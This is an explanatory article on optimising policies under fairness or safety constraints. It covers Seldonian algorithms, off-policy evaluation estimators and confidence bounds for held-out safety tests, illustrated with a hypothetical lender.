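# Optimising policies under fairness or safety constraints and checking the constraints on held-out data

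## What it means to optimise a policy under a constraint

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a decision-maker observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Spam filters, formulas for insulin doses and language models are all policies. Policy optimisation searches a class of rules for the one with the highest expected score, where the score measures whatever the user wants more of, such as accuracy, profit or clicks. Constrained policy optimisation adds a limit on something the user wants to avoid, such as predictions that tend to be too low for women or a treatment that makes dangerous side effects more frequent. Both the score and the harm depend on people to whom the policy has not yet been applied. A program can only estimate them from past records, and the estimates can be wrong. Some methods therefore keep part of the records out of the search, test the chosen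 policy on that part, and return no policy if it fails.

An invented lender will serve as the example. For each applicant the lender sees income, debts and payment history, and the policy answers "grant" or "refuse". The score is profit, meaning interest on the loans that customers repay minus losses on the loans that they do not. The lender wants the highest expected profit per applicant, but with a limit. Applicants whom the policy refuses although they would have repaid must make up at most 10% of all applicants. Written as a constraint function g, where values of 0 or below are acceptable, the limit for a policy θ is

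g(θ) = Pr(θ refuses the applicant, and the applicant would have repaid) − 0.10.

Profit and the limit conflict. A lender who refuses nobody has g = −0.10, well inside the limit, but pays for every default. A stricter rule reduces defaults but increases wrongful refusals. The lender uses recorded data, here 1,000 past applications, to find the best level of strictness. Suppose the lender granted all 1,000 as a trial, so the records show whether each applicant repaid. Ordinary lending records lack this information for refused applicants, who never get the chance to repay, so estimating harm from these records takes extra work.

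### Three ways to state the wish

The most familiar way is to use a penalty, also known as a soft constraint. The lender subtracts a price λ from the profit for each wrongful refusal and maximises what remains. For example, the lender might have three policies to choose from. A strict one earns £60 per applicant and wrongly refuses 16% of applicants, a moderate one earns £52 and wrongly refuses 9%, and a lenient one earns £30 and wrongly refuses 2%. The lender wants the moderate policy, which has the highest penalised score when the price is between about £114 and £314 per wrongful refusal. A lower price favours the strict policy, and a higher one favours the lenient policy. If the strict policy earned £70 instead, the lower end of the range would rise to about £257, and a price of £200 would select the strict policy, which breaks the limit. The right price depends on the profits and wrongful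 refusal rates of the available policies, which the lender does not know.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) worked through a synthetic hiring problem in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. A program predicts applicants' aptitude from a number for résumé quality. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and the résumé number equals aptitude plus noise. The most accurate prediction is two thirds of the résumé number. On average, this is a third of a point too low for group A and a third too high for group B, a gap of 0.67 on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3. Neither group is a minority, the records contain no bias, and more data would not close the gap, because it comes from the goal of accuracy. To bring the average gap under 0.1 by penalising it, the researchers needed a penalty weight of about 4.9. They found that weight by averaging over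 1,000 fresh training sets, which they could generate because they had defined the distribution themselves. An employer with only one training set could not do this.

Even with the right penalty weight, the gap between groups can by chance be zero in the training data and large among new applicants. In the same experiments, the penalised regression always returned a solution, but with small training sets that solution often exceeded the limit.

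If the lender could say how much money or goodwill it loses through a wrongful refusal, a penalty would express its aim exactly, and Thomas and colleagues recommend methods that balance several objectives when no single one is paramount. They object to making users who have a limit in mind translate it into a penalty weight. A lender and a regulator can debate a limit of 10% of applicants without any data analysis, but they would need such analysis to debate the weight that produces 10%. An algorithm could also tune the weight from the data, and Thomas and colleagues would count it as one of their own kind if it came with a guarantee for finite samples.

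The second way is to restrict the set of policies, which optimisation textbooks call a hard constraint. The lender removes every policy with g above 0 and chooses the most profitable of the rest. This works for the three policies above because the example gave their refusal rates in the whole population of applicants. To compute those rates, the lender would need the joint distribution of incomes, debts, histories and repayment. Rates estimated from its records are unreliable. A policy whose true rate is 11% will show 10% or less in more than a third of samples of 200 applicants, and a search for the most profitable policy can easily select one that exceeds the limit but passes in the sample.

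Safe policies are even harder to list when the policies are complicated. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a neural network that controls a robot. A user who wants the robot never to hurt anyone cannot tell which settings of the network are harmless, so cannot restrict the search to them. Adding a penalty for injuries does not guarantee safety either, because the search may stop at an imperfect network that still injures people. An older refinement, the chance-constrained program, tolerates a small probability of harm instead of forbidding it. Its standard form, too, assumes that the user knows the distribution of the uncertain quantities, and the variants that relax this assumption tend to need other strong ones, such as convexity.

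The third way applies the probability to the whole procedure that turns records into a policy, so the requirement covers the policy that the procedure finally returns. Requiring a fixed policy θ to be safe with 95% probability would bring the lender back to the restricted set, because a fixed policy either exceeds the 10% limit or does not, and its probability of being safe is therefore 0 or 1. Admitting every policy that the data support with 95% confidence is not enough either, because each admission can be an error and the chances of error can add up. With twenty policies, the chance of ending with an unsafe one can reach 100% in the worst case.

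### The Seldonian optimisation problem

Thomas and colleagues state the third way as a search over algorithms:

maximise f(a) over all algorithms a in a set A, subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

They call it a Seldonian optimisation problem, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who makes probabilistic forecasts of the future. In the lender's case the symbols have these meanings:

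| Symbol | Meaning | For the lender |
|---|---|---|
| D | All the data that the algorithm receives | The records of 1,000 past applicants |
| a | An algorithm, that is, a function from data to a policy | The program that turns records into a lending rule |
| a(D) | The policy that comes out | The lending rule that the program returns |
| f(a) | The usefulness of the algorithm | The expected profit from the rules that the program returns |
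| g | Harm, with values above 0 unacceptable | The share of applicants wrongly refused, minus 0.10 |
| δ | The failure probability that the user accepts | 0.05, for instance |

The only random thing in the constraint is D. If a different thousand people had applied, the program would have returned a different rule, with a different rate of wrongful refusals. If 1,000 lenders each drew their own records from the same population and ran the same program with δ = 0.05, at most about 50 of them should get a rule that wrongly refuses more than 10% of applicants. The 10% is a share of applicants, while the 5% is a share of possible data sets. The guarantee applies only to the population that supplied the records, so it doesn't cover next year's applicants if they differ from that population.

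A user can impose several constraints, each with its own g and δ, and the formulation requires each to hold separately. If two constraints each have a δ of 5%, at least one of them can therefore fail up to 10% of the time. A lender who needs both to hold together with 95% probability has to write them as a single constraint.

The practical benefit is a division of labour between the algorithm's designer and its user. The designer must use statistics to make sure that the inequality holds. The user supplies g and δ but does not need to know the value of g for any policy. The lender, for example, only has to be able to recognise a wrongful refusal in the records.

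Finding the algorithm with the highest possible f is generally intractable, so a Seldonian algorithm only has to satisfy the constraints while aiming for a high f. An algorithm is quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on an assumption that is reasonable but not strictly true, such as that an average is normally distributed.

### The procedure in outline

The usual construction has four steps.

1. The program splits the records into candidate data and held-out data. The 2019 regression algorithms put 20% in the first part and 80% in the second, which gives the lender 200 applicants to search with and 800 to test on.
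2. On the candidate data it searches for one policy, the one with the highest estimated profit among those that it predicts will pass the coming test.
3. On the held-out data it measures that policy's rate of wrongful refusals and adds a margin for sampling error. If the policy wrongly refuses 8% of the 800, a standard 95% upper bound is about 9.6% and the policy passes. At 9% the bound is about 10.7% and it fails.
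4. If the policy passes, the program returns it. Otherwise the program returns "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a policy chosen for doing well on certain records will look better on those records than it really is. The 800 applicants had no part in the choice, so their outcomes give an unbiased estimate of the policy's performance, and the chance of an unsafe policy stays at or below δ however badly the search went. A bad search lowers the lender's profit or ends in a refusal.

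Other constructions can satisfy the same inequality. The framework developers' tutorial, *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, calls it a common misconception that the one above is "the" Seldonian algorithm. For sequences of decisions, such as daily insulin doses, the program in the 2019 paper instead tests all the policies under consideration and then chooses among those that pass.

Formally, "No Solution Found" counts as a possible output with g at most 0. This guarantees that at least one Seldonian algorithm exists, the useless one that always refuses. The objective f is there to rule that one out. A refusal may mean that there are too few records or that the user has asked for something impossible. In the hiring problem, for example, no single prediction rule can give the two groups both nearly equal average predictions and nearly equal average errors.

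If the program refuses to return a new lending rule, the lender would normally keep the existing one. That is sensible if the existing rule is tolerable, but the procedure has not checked whether it is. If the old rule wrongly rejects 15% of applicants, it will continue to do so, and the guarantee will still formally hold because it covers only what the program returns. A new lender with no existing rule is worse off still, and Thomas and colleagues concede that the formulation may not be viable where a decision other than a refusal has to be made.

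### Where the formulation came from

The procedure is older than the general problem. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used it for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a policy makes a sequence of dependent decisions. The user chose a floor for performance and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm had at most a δ probability of returning a policy below the floor. It already used one-fifth of the data to search for a policy, tested the result once on the rest, and could return "No Solution Found". One case study used digital marketing data from a large company, where a worse policy means fewer clicks on advertisements. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), treated bounding a new policy's performance from records that other policies produced as a problem in its own right.

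The 2015 work had no separate notion of harm, so a user could forbid only a drop in the score. In the lender's case, that would guarantee against falling profits without protecting the applicants. The 2017 preprint introduced the general constraint g and the name, with examples from regression and reinforcement learning. The version in *Science*, which the journal first received in November 2016 and published in November 2019, added classification and comparisons with other fairness methods.

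### What the user still has to supply

Both the preprint and the *Science* paper state near the beginning that the framework does not give machines morality or human-like values, and that it does not prevent harms the user never considered. It helps a user who knows what to forbid but has lacked a way to enforce it.

The lender's constraint limits total wrongful refusals, however they are distributed among groups. If 8% of applicants belong to some ethnic minority, a policy could refuse every one of them and still satisfy the limit, so long as its wrongful refusals of everyone else came to no more than 2% of all applicants. The limit is also set as a share of all applicants. If only half of them would repay, 10% of all applicants is 20% of the creditworthy ones, so a lender who meant 10% of creditworthy applicants has set a limit twice as loose as intended. A larger held-out set would expose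 neither problem, since the test would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

The group's software, Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, also lets users write their own definitions of fairness. Loan repayment is among its listed applications. In a tutorial on credit risk, Seldonian ML stresses that the definitions used there may not be the right ones in reality.

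## Estimating score and harm from recorded decisions

Granting all 1,000 applications as a trial would be expensive, because the lender would pay for every default. The lender usually has to work from ordinary records, which lack outcomes for refused applicants. Athey and Wager (2018), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, describe this with potential outcomes. Each person has a potential outcome for each possible action, but the data contain only the outcome of the action taken. A new policy would grant some loans that the old one refused, so its profit and harm depend partly on outcomes that nobody observed.

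Off-policy evaluation uses recorded decisions that one policy made to estimate how another policy would perform. The policy that made the recorded decisions is the behaviour policy, or the old policy for short.

### Weighting the recorded outcomes

Suppose 1,000 borderline applicants have the same recorded details, and the old policy granted each a loan at random with probability 0.2. It made 200 loans. Of these borrowers, 150 repaid and earned the lender £100 each, and 50 defaulted and cost it £200 each, so the loans earned £5,000 in total, or £25 each on average. Refusals earned nothing. A new policy would grant each applicant a loan with probability 0.6. Since this is three times the old probability, each recorded loan counts three times, and each recorded refusal counts half (0.4 divided by 0.8). The weighted profit is 3 × £5,000 divided by 1,000 applicants, or £15 each. This is correct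 because 60% of applicants would get a loan that earns £25 on average.

This method is importance sampling. Write b(a|x) for the probability that the old policy takes action a for an applicant with features x, and π(a|x) for the new policy's probability. The estimate is the average of y × π(a|x) / b(a|x), where y is the recorded outcome. Its expected value for applicants with features x is

Σₐ b(a|x) × [π(a|x) / b(a|x)] × E[y | x, a] = Σₐ π(a|x) × E[y | x, a].

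The old policy's probabilities cancel, so the right-hand side is the expected outcome under the new policy. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of records, and the lender does not need a model of who repays.

### What the weights require

The lender has to know b(a|x). If a computer drew the decisions at random, it could have stored the probabilities. If loan officers made them, the lender must estimate the probabilities from the records. Estimating them adds bias, as *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes for recommender systems.

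The old policy must also have sometimes taken every action that the new policy might take. This condition is called overlap or positivity. If the old policy refused everyone with debts above £20,000 and the new one would grant some of them loans, the records contain no evidence about those loans. The program gives no error message, because without such records it never divides by zero. When outcomes cannot be negative, the missing cases make the estimate too low on average.

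*Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by limiting the search to policies that multiply the old policy's odds of treatment by some factor. Doubling the odds, for example, raises a probability of 0.2 to one third but leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, and no record gets a weight above 2. However, such a policy can never try anything that the old one ruled out.

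Hidden confounding, in which something missing from the records influenced both the action and the outcome, is harder to detect. Suppose a loan officer meets the applicants and half of them strike him as reliable, but he doesn't record this. Of these, 90% would repay, against 50% of the rest. He grants loans to 36% of the reliable half and 4% of the others, which is again 20% overall. In the records, 86% of borrowers repay and a loan earns £58 on average. Among all applicants, only 70% would repay and the average loan would earn £10. A larger sample would narrow the uncertainty without correcting the overestimate. Held-out data would not reveal the error, since the same officer made those decisions too.

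Zhao and colleagues also list consistency as an assumption. The recorded outcome of an action must be the one that the action would produce under the new policy. The action must not come in different versions, and one person's treatment must not affect another person. A lender that doubles the size of its loans breaks this condition.

Randomising the old policy's decisions by computer deals with both the unknown probabilities and the hidden confounding. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, report that operators of one-step systems such as recommenders often add a small amount of random choice to make their logs usable for this kind of estimation. For the lender, that would mean making a few loans it expects to lose money on.

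### Harm and group-specific outcomes

The derivation holds for any outcome y, not only profit. To estimate the share of applicants who would default under the new policy, the lender sets y to 1 for a default and 0 otherwise and keeps the same weights. Each of the 50 defaults counts three times, so the estimate is 150 in 1,000, or 15%. To estimate the rate for a particular group, the lender averages the weighted outcomes over that group's records only. This estimate is imprecise for small groups. If 80 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, only about 16 of them received loans, and the group's estimate depends on those 16.

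To estimate wrongful refusals, the lender has to adjust the weights, because the evidence comes only from applicants who received loans and repaid them. Each of these applicants represents similar people whom the new policy would refuse, so the weight is the new policy's probability of refusing divided by the old policy's probability of granting, here 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. With this weight, the 150 repaid loans imply that the new policy would wrongly refuse 30% of applicants in this group. Some fairness measures don't require outcomes. For example, to compare how often a policy would grant loans to two groups, the lender only has to run it on the recorded applications.

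Missing overlap pushes down the estimates of both score and harm. Underestimating the score makes the lender cautious, whereas underestimating harm is dangerous because it lets an unsafe policy through. In his dissertation, Thomas obtains upper bounds by reversing the scale of the outcomes before weighting them. For harm, this means estimating the share of harmless outcomes and subtracting it from 1. An action that the old policy never took then adds nothing to the harmless share, so it counts as fully harmful.

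### Predicting the missing outcomes

Instead of reweighting, the lender could use direct modelling, which fits a model m(x, a) to predict the outcome of each action for each applicant and averages the predictions under the new policy. This avoids large weights, so the estimates vary little from sample to sample. It also gives an estimate when there is no overlap, but that estimate is an extrapolation. If the model has the wrong form, collecting more records will not remove the resulting error.

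Doubly robust estimation starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For each record it computes

Σₐ π(a|x) m(x, a) + [π(A|x) / b(A|x)] × (y − m(x, A)),

where A is the action actually taken, and then averages over the records. Suppose the model predicts £40 per loan when the truth is £25. The direct estimate for the new policy is 0.6 × £40 = £24. The recorded loans fall short of the prediction by £15 on average, and 200 of them with a weight of 3 lower the average by £9 per applicant, which restores the correct £15. The table compares the methods when the lender also gets the old policy's probability wrong, believing that it was 0.3.

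| Method | Both inputs right | Model wrong | Probability wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | £15 | £15 | £10 | £10 |
| Direct modelling | £15 | £24 | £15 | £24 |
| Doubly robust | £15 | £15 | £15 | £18 |

When both inputs are wrong, the correction removes only £6 of the £9 error. In general, the remaining error behaves like the product of the two input errors, so two moderately accurate inputs can give an accurate estimate. This matters most when the lender must estimate the old probabilities from data. Athey and Wager measure the loss from using the policy a search finds instead of the best one in its class. If the probabilities are known, weighting alone shrinks this loss in proportion to 1/√n for n records. The loss generally shrinks more slowly when the probabilities are estimated. Their doubly robust method restores the 1/√n rate, but only as a large-sample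 result.

The correction reduces the variance only if the model's predictions track the outcomes closely enough, and a poor model adds noise. *Lecture 15* (Brunskill, 2019) presents the model as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that one subtracts to cancel noise. The lender should fit the model on records not used in the evaluation, such as the candidate data, because a model fitted to the test outcomes can bias the result.

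### Decisions in sequence

Suppose the lender reviews each customer's credit limit every month and either raises it or leaves it alone. An episode is now a sequence of states, actions and outcomes, and the return is the total outcome. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities with which customers react. The customers' reactions have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and leave

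w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / b(a_H|s_H)]

for an episode of H steps. The average of w times the return is again unbiased, provided that overlap and the absence of hidden causes hold at every step.

The trouble comes from multiplying. Let the old policy choose each action with probability 0.5 and the new one use 0.9 and 0.1. A step's ratio is then 1.8 or 0.2. The average ratio is 1, but the average squared ratio is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. Over independent steps the squares multiply too:

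| Steps | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 recorded episodes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | about 6,100 |
| 10 | about 141 | about 71 |
| 20 | about 19,800 | about half an episode |

The last column, 10,000 divided by the mean squared weight, is roughly the number of episodes under the new policy that would give an equally precise estimate. At 20 steps, the new policy picks its preferred action at least 18 times in about two thirds of its episodes, while the old policy does so in about one episode in 5,000. About two of the 10,000 records therefore have to represent most of the new policy's episodes, and nearly all the others have weights close to zero.

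A new policy that stays near the old one avoids this. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the mean squared weight is 1.01 per step and 1.22 after 20 steps, so 10,000 episodes still give an effective sample size of about 8,200. Jiang and Xie's error bound for importance sampling follows the same pattern. It grows with √(Cᴴ/n), where C is the largest ratio any single step can have. For a single step (H = 1), the bound resembles the one for an ordinary held-out test, but for long tasks it stays useful only if C is very close to 1.

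Data can also make the variance of the weights look much smaller than it is. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the true variance rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 73,000 at 32 and 5.8 billion at 64. An estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the episodes that produce the variance are too rare to appear in the sample. A lender who computed a margin of error from such data would make it far too small. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), by contrast, the weighted values often grew too large for the computer's number format.

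Two standard modifications help somewhat. Per-decision importance sampling weights each month's outcome only by the decisions up to that month, since later decisions cannot affect it. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns but makes it biased. With a single episode the weight cancels, so the expected estimate is the old policy's performance. Thomas found that 95% lower bounds built on a weighted estimator were wrong far more often than 5% of the time when there were few episodes and the new policy was worse than the old. He argues that this does little damage if the user only wants to know whether the new policy beats the old one. That argument does not apply to a fixed limit on harm. If the old policy harms 3% of customers, the new one harms 8% and the limit is 5%,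 an estimate biased towards the old policy's rate can fall below the limit, and the new policy would pass.

### Bounding an average with rare, huge values

The safety test needs a confidence bound as well as an estimate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, computed such bounds for mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. They used 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, which relies on the largest possible value, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, even though the expected return cannot be negative. A bound that also uses the sample variance gave −129,703.

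Their remedy was to replace every weighted return above a cut-off c by c. Clipping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With n episodes and V for the sample variance of the clipped returns, the bound is

clipped average − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The formula now contains c instead of the billion. Raising the cut-off c increases the last term, but setting it too low discards too much of the average. The best value in this task was around 100, which makes the last term about 0.009. Because c must be chosen without using the episodes that go into the bound, a twentieth of the data was set aside for choosing it. The resulting bound was 0.154, compared with 0.055 for the best of the older methods.

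Thomas and colleagues also evaluated an advertising policy in a simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a large company's website. The old policy produced about 0.0765 clicks per episode of 20 advertisements and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million episodes, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's clicks per episode reached 0.077, just enough to establish an improvement, and 5 million raised it to 0.0803. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that many episodes, but a hospital or the lender with 1,000 applicants cannot.

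Clipping is safe when estimating a score but not when estimating harm, because harm that occurs mainly in heavily weighted episodes would almost disappear from the average. The upper bound on harm therefore again has to come from the weighted share of harmless episodes, which makes it loose when harm is rare. In the ten-step example above, with 10,000 episodes and harm in 1% of them, the standard error of the harmless share is about 0.12 if harm is unrelated to the weights. The lender could not confirm that the policy meets even a 10% limit, although it is well within it.

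### Using models and states on long tasks

For sequences, the usual direct method is fitted Q evaluation. It predicts the total future outcome from a state and an action by repeated regression, where each regression uses the previous one's predictions for the next state. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) tested a simpler direct method, a learned model of the environment, on mountain car. Each round supplied 300 episodes, 20 for training and the rest for testing. Weighted importance sampling never detected that the learned policies outperformed the old one, but the learned model and a weighted doubly robust estimator both did. The 95% bounds came from resampling the test data, which measures chance variation but does not reveal whether the model has the wrong form. Mountain car has simple physics, so success there is weak evidence that the learned model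 would work for patients or borrowers.

Much recent work instead changes what the weights compare. Jiang and Xie give an example with two actions and one state that never changes. A moderate amount of data should be enough to evaluate any policy in this example, but ordinary importance sampling needs exponentially many episodes because it treats every sequence of actions as a separate case. If the current state contains everything in the past that matters for the future (the Markov property), one can weight each step by the ratio of how often the two policies reach that state, multiplied by the ratio of their probabilities of taking the current action. When the state never changes, the first ratio is 1, so the mean squared weight of each step is still 1.64 after 20 steps, instead of 19,800.

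Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, merge all histories that have the same possible futures and weight them by the ratio of the two policies' chances of reaching the merged group. They tested the method, forward-flow importance sampling, on two simulators of sepsis treatment. On ICU-Sepsis the errors were:

| Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
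|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | +0.032 | 0.410 | 0.412 |
| Weighted importance sampling | +0.034 | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | −0.322 | 0.018 | 0.323 |
| Doubly robust | −0.286 | 0.203 | 0.351 |
| Forward-flow, weighted | +0.004 | 0.026 | 0.027 |

On the other simulator, the weighted forward-flow method had an error of 0.057, compared with 0.291 for weighted importance sampling. Fitted Q evaluation is the clearest example of the danger of direct methods. Its estimates hardly varied but were wrong by about 18 times their standard deviation, so a margin based on that variation would have been far too small to cover the true value. It underestimated the return here, and the same error in an estimate of harm would let unsafe policies pass the check.

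These gains depend on simulators whose states the researchers can list and compare. Real records may omit part of the state, such as a customer's new job or a patient's earlier illness. According to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026), the variance of general methods, including doubly robust ones, then grows exponentially with the length of the task. Even with a complete state, the weights become large wherever the new policy often visits states that the old one rarely did. Assuming the wrong structure leaves an error that more data cannot remove. In *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026), one estimator assumed a fixed pattern in how users browse a ranked list. Its variance fell from 3.1 to 0.1 as the data grew, but its squared bias stayed above 1.5.

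Medical researchers, who usually do not know the probabilities behind doctors' decisions, currently combine several methods. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports estimates from a learned simulator, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator side by side. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) fits clinicians' action probabilities on separate data, clips the weights in its main doubly robust estimate and repeats the analysis without clipping. Such comparisons can expose an estimate that depends on one model or a few huge weights, but not hidden confounding, because every estimator uses the same records. For example, if doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked stronger than their charts suggested,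 all the estimates can agree that the drug works better than it does.

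## How the test on held-out data works

Every estimate of harm contains chance error, and a search for the best policy tends to pick policies whose harm has been underestimated. Suppose the lender wants at most 10% wrongful refusals and compares 1,000 policies that would all wrongly refuse 12% of applicants. If it measures each policy on a separate sample of 200 applicants, the average count is 24 wrongful refusals, but the lowest is typically 10 or 11, or about 5%. Even a 95% upper confidence bound computed from that policy's 200 applicants is about 8%, so the policy appears to meet the 10% limit although its true rate is 12%.

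The bound would have been fine for a policy chosen in advance, since it is too low for only about one policy in twenty. But the lender looked at 1,000 policies and kept the one with the most extreme error. Thomas and colleagues make the same point with two policies in their 2015 work on policy improvement. If a program tests both on all the data and returns one that passes, its chance of error can reach 2δ. Real programs measure all their policies on the same records, so similar policies have similar errors and the selected policy's error is less extreme than in the example. But an ordinary search tries far more than 1,000 settings. The lender has no simple way to work out how large the resulting bias is.

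Testing on held-out data removes the effect of this luck. On 800 applicants not used in the search, the lucky policy will show around 12% again and has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a 95% test.

### From records to an upper bound

The test starts once the search has chosen a single candidate policy θ. For each held-out applicant, the program computes a number whose expected value is g(θ). In the lender's case, this number is 1 − 0.10 if θ would wrongly refuse the applicant and 0 − 0.10 otherwise. If an old policy made the recorded decisions, an importance weight replaces the 1. The program averages these numbers over the m held-out applicants and adds a margin for chance error to get the upper bound U. It accepts θ only if U is at most 0.

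For some constraints, the test has fewer numbers to average than there are held-out records. To bound the difference in average prediction error between two groups, Thomas and colleagues pair each person from one group with a person from the other and subtract their errors. If 64 of the 800 held-out applicants are in the smaller group, the test has only 64 differences to average.

The margin must be large enough that, for any fixed policy, U falls below the true g with probability at most δ. The formulas below achieve this, exactly or approximately, assuming that the records are independent draws from the population in which the lender will use the policy. Repeat applications by the same customer break this assumption, so the lender should at least keep each customer's applications on the same side of the split.

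**Hoeffding's inequality** gives the upper bound

average + b √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)),

where b is the width of the range in which the values must lie. It requires a known range and nothing else about the distribution. Suppose the candidate wrongly refuses 6% of held-out applicants and δ is 0.05. The margin then has to shrink to 4 percentage points, which takes ln(20) / (2 × 0.04²), or about 940 cases. If importance weights of up to 2 double the range, the number quadruples to about 3,750. The bound is this wide because it in effect assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4 for values between 0 and 1, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains. A yes/no outcome with a rate of 6% has a variance of only 0.056.

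**The empirical Bernstein bound** has the same form as the bound for clipped returns above, and V is again the sample variance. For values between 0 and 1, Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove the version

average + √(2V ln(2/δ) / m) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

This bound needs no assumptions beyond Hoeffding's, and with it the lender needs about 620 cases. The last term accounts for the risk that the sample variance is too low. In the lender's example, this term makes the bound wider than Hoeffding's when there are fewer than about 220 cases. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) likewise reports that such bounds have an advantage when the variance is low and the sample is large.

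**The Student t bound** is

average + t s / √m,

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is a multiplier from Student's distribution, about 1.66 for δ = 0.05 and 100 cases. This is the bound that *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* uses. It is exact only if the sample average is normally distributed, which becomes roughly true as m grows. The lender needs about 100 cases.

### Whether the small sample is enough

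The figure of 100 cases is too optimistic. With 100 cases and a limit of 10%, the t test passes any policy with at most 6 wrongful refusals. A policy whose true rate is just above 10% has 6 or fewer in about 12% of samples, so a lender who asked for a failure probability of 5% gets one of 12%. With 800 cases it is still nearly 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) similarly finds that, in tests of language models, error bars based on the normal approximation are usually far too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred examples.

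Thomas and colleagues (2015) tested lower bounds in a simulation. Lower bounds suit a score, but a test for harm needs an upper bound. They drew samples of between 20 and 2,000 values from a distribution with a long tail of high values, and computed 95% lower bounds on its mean. Over 100,000 trials, the t bound was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its error rate approached 5% in large ones. A bound that doesn't assume normality was never wrong. Uncommon harms produce the same kind of skewed data. A sample that happens to miss the long tail has a low average and a small spread, so its lower bound is cautious but its upper bound is too low.

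For yes/no outcomes, the Clopper–Pearson interval (cited in *STaR-Bets*, 2025) is an exact alternative. Its upper end is the highest true rate at which the binomial probability of seeing as few events as were observed is still at least δ. With this interval, the lender needs about 170 cases.

When the outcomes can take any value in a known range, rather than just yes or no, the lender can use a bound from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which treats the safety test as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the policy's risk exceeds the limit, and the program accepts the policy if the p-value is at most δ. The p-value combines a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with Bentkus's binomial bound, and it is valid for any sample size.

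| Bound | What it assumes, besides independent records | Cases needed at an observed 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Known range | about 940 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Known range | about 620 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | Known range | about 250 |
| Clopper–Pearson | Yes/no outcomes | about 170 |
| Student t | Normally distributed average | about 100 |

In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues warn that algorithms with strict guarantees can need impractical amounts of data, and they offer the t bound as a compromise that medical researchers also accept. Judging by the table, Hoeffding's inequality accounts for most of the extra data. A lender who counts wrongful refusals needs only about 70 more cases for the strict guarantee than for the approximate one, and so has little reason to choose the approximate one. The t bound is easier to defend when the outcomes have no known range, or when importance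 weights make the range enormous.

Newer bounds are based on betting. A hypothetical gambler bets on each applicant in turn that the policy's harm is below the limit, at odds that would be fair if the harm were exactly at the limit. If the harm is at or above the limit, the gambler's money cannot grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the initial stake is at most 5%. The test can therefore accept the policy at δ = 0.05 if the money reaches that level. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* develops intervals of this type that stay valid whenever the user stops collecting data. With the other bounds, a lender who checked after every new applicant and stopped at the first pass would wrongly accept a policy with probability greater than δ.

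### Harms that almost never happen

Suppose the limit is 0.1%, such as one harmful answer in 1,000 from a language model. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of m cases would contain no harmful ones with probability 0.999ᵐ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases. To certify a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the user therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no harmful ones. If the sample contains one harmful case, the user needs about 4,740 cases, and if it contains two, about 6,300.

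The other bounds do much worse here. With no events observed, the empirical Bernstein bound requires about 8,600 cases and Hoeffding's inequality about 1.5 million. The t bound has the opposite problem of accepting a policy on too little data. If no harm appears in the sample, the sample standard deviation and therefore the margin are 0, so the policy passes after ten cases or even two. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, ten times the limit, has a 37% chance of giving none in 100 cases, and the t test would then accept it.

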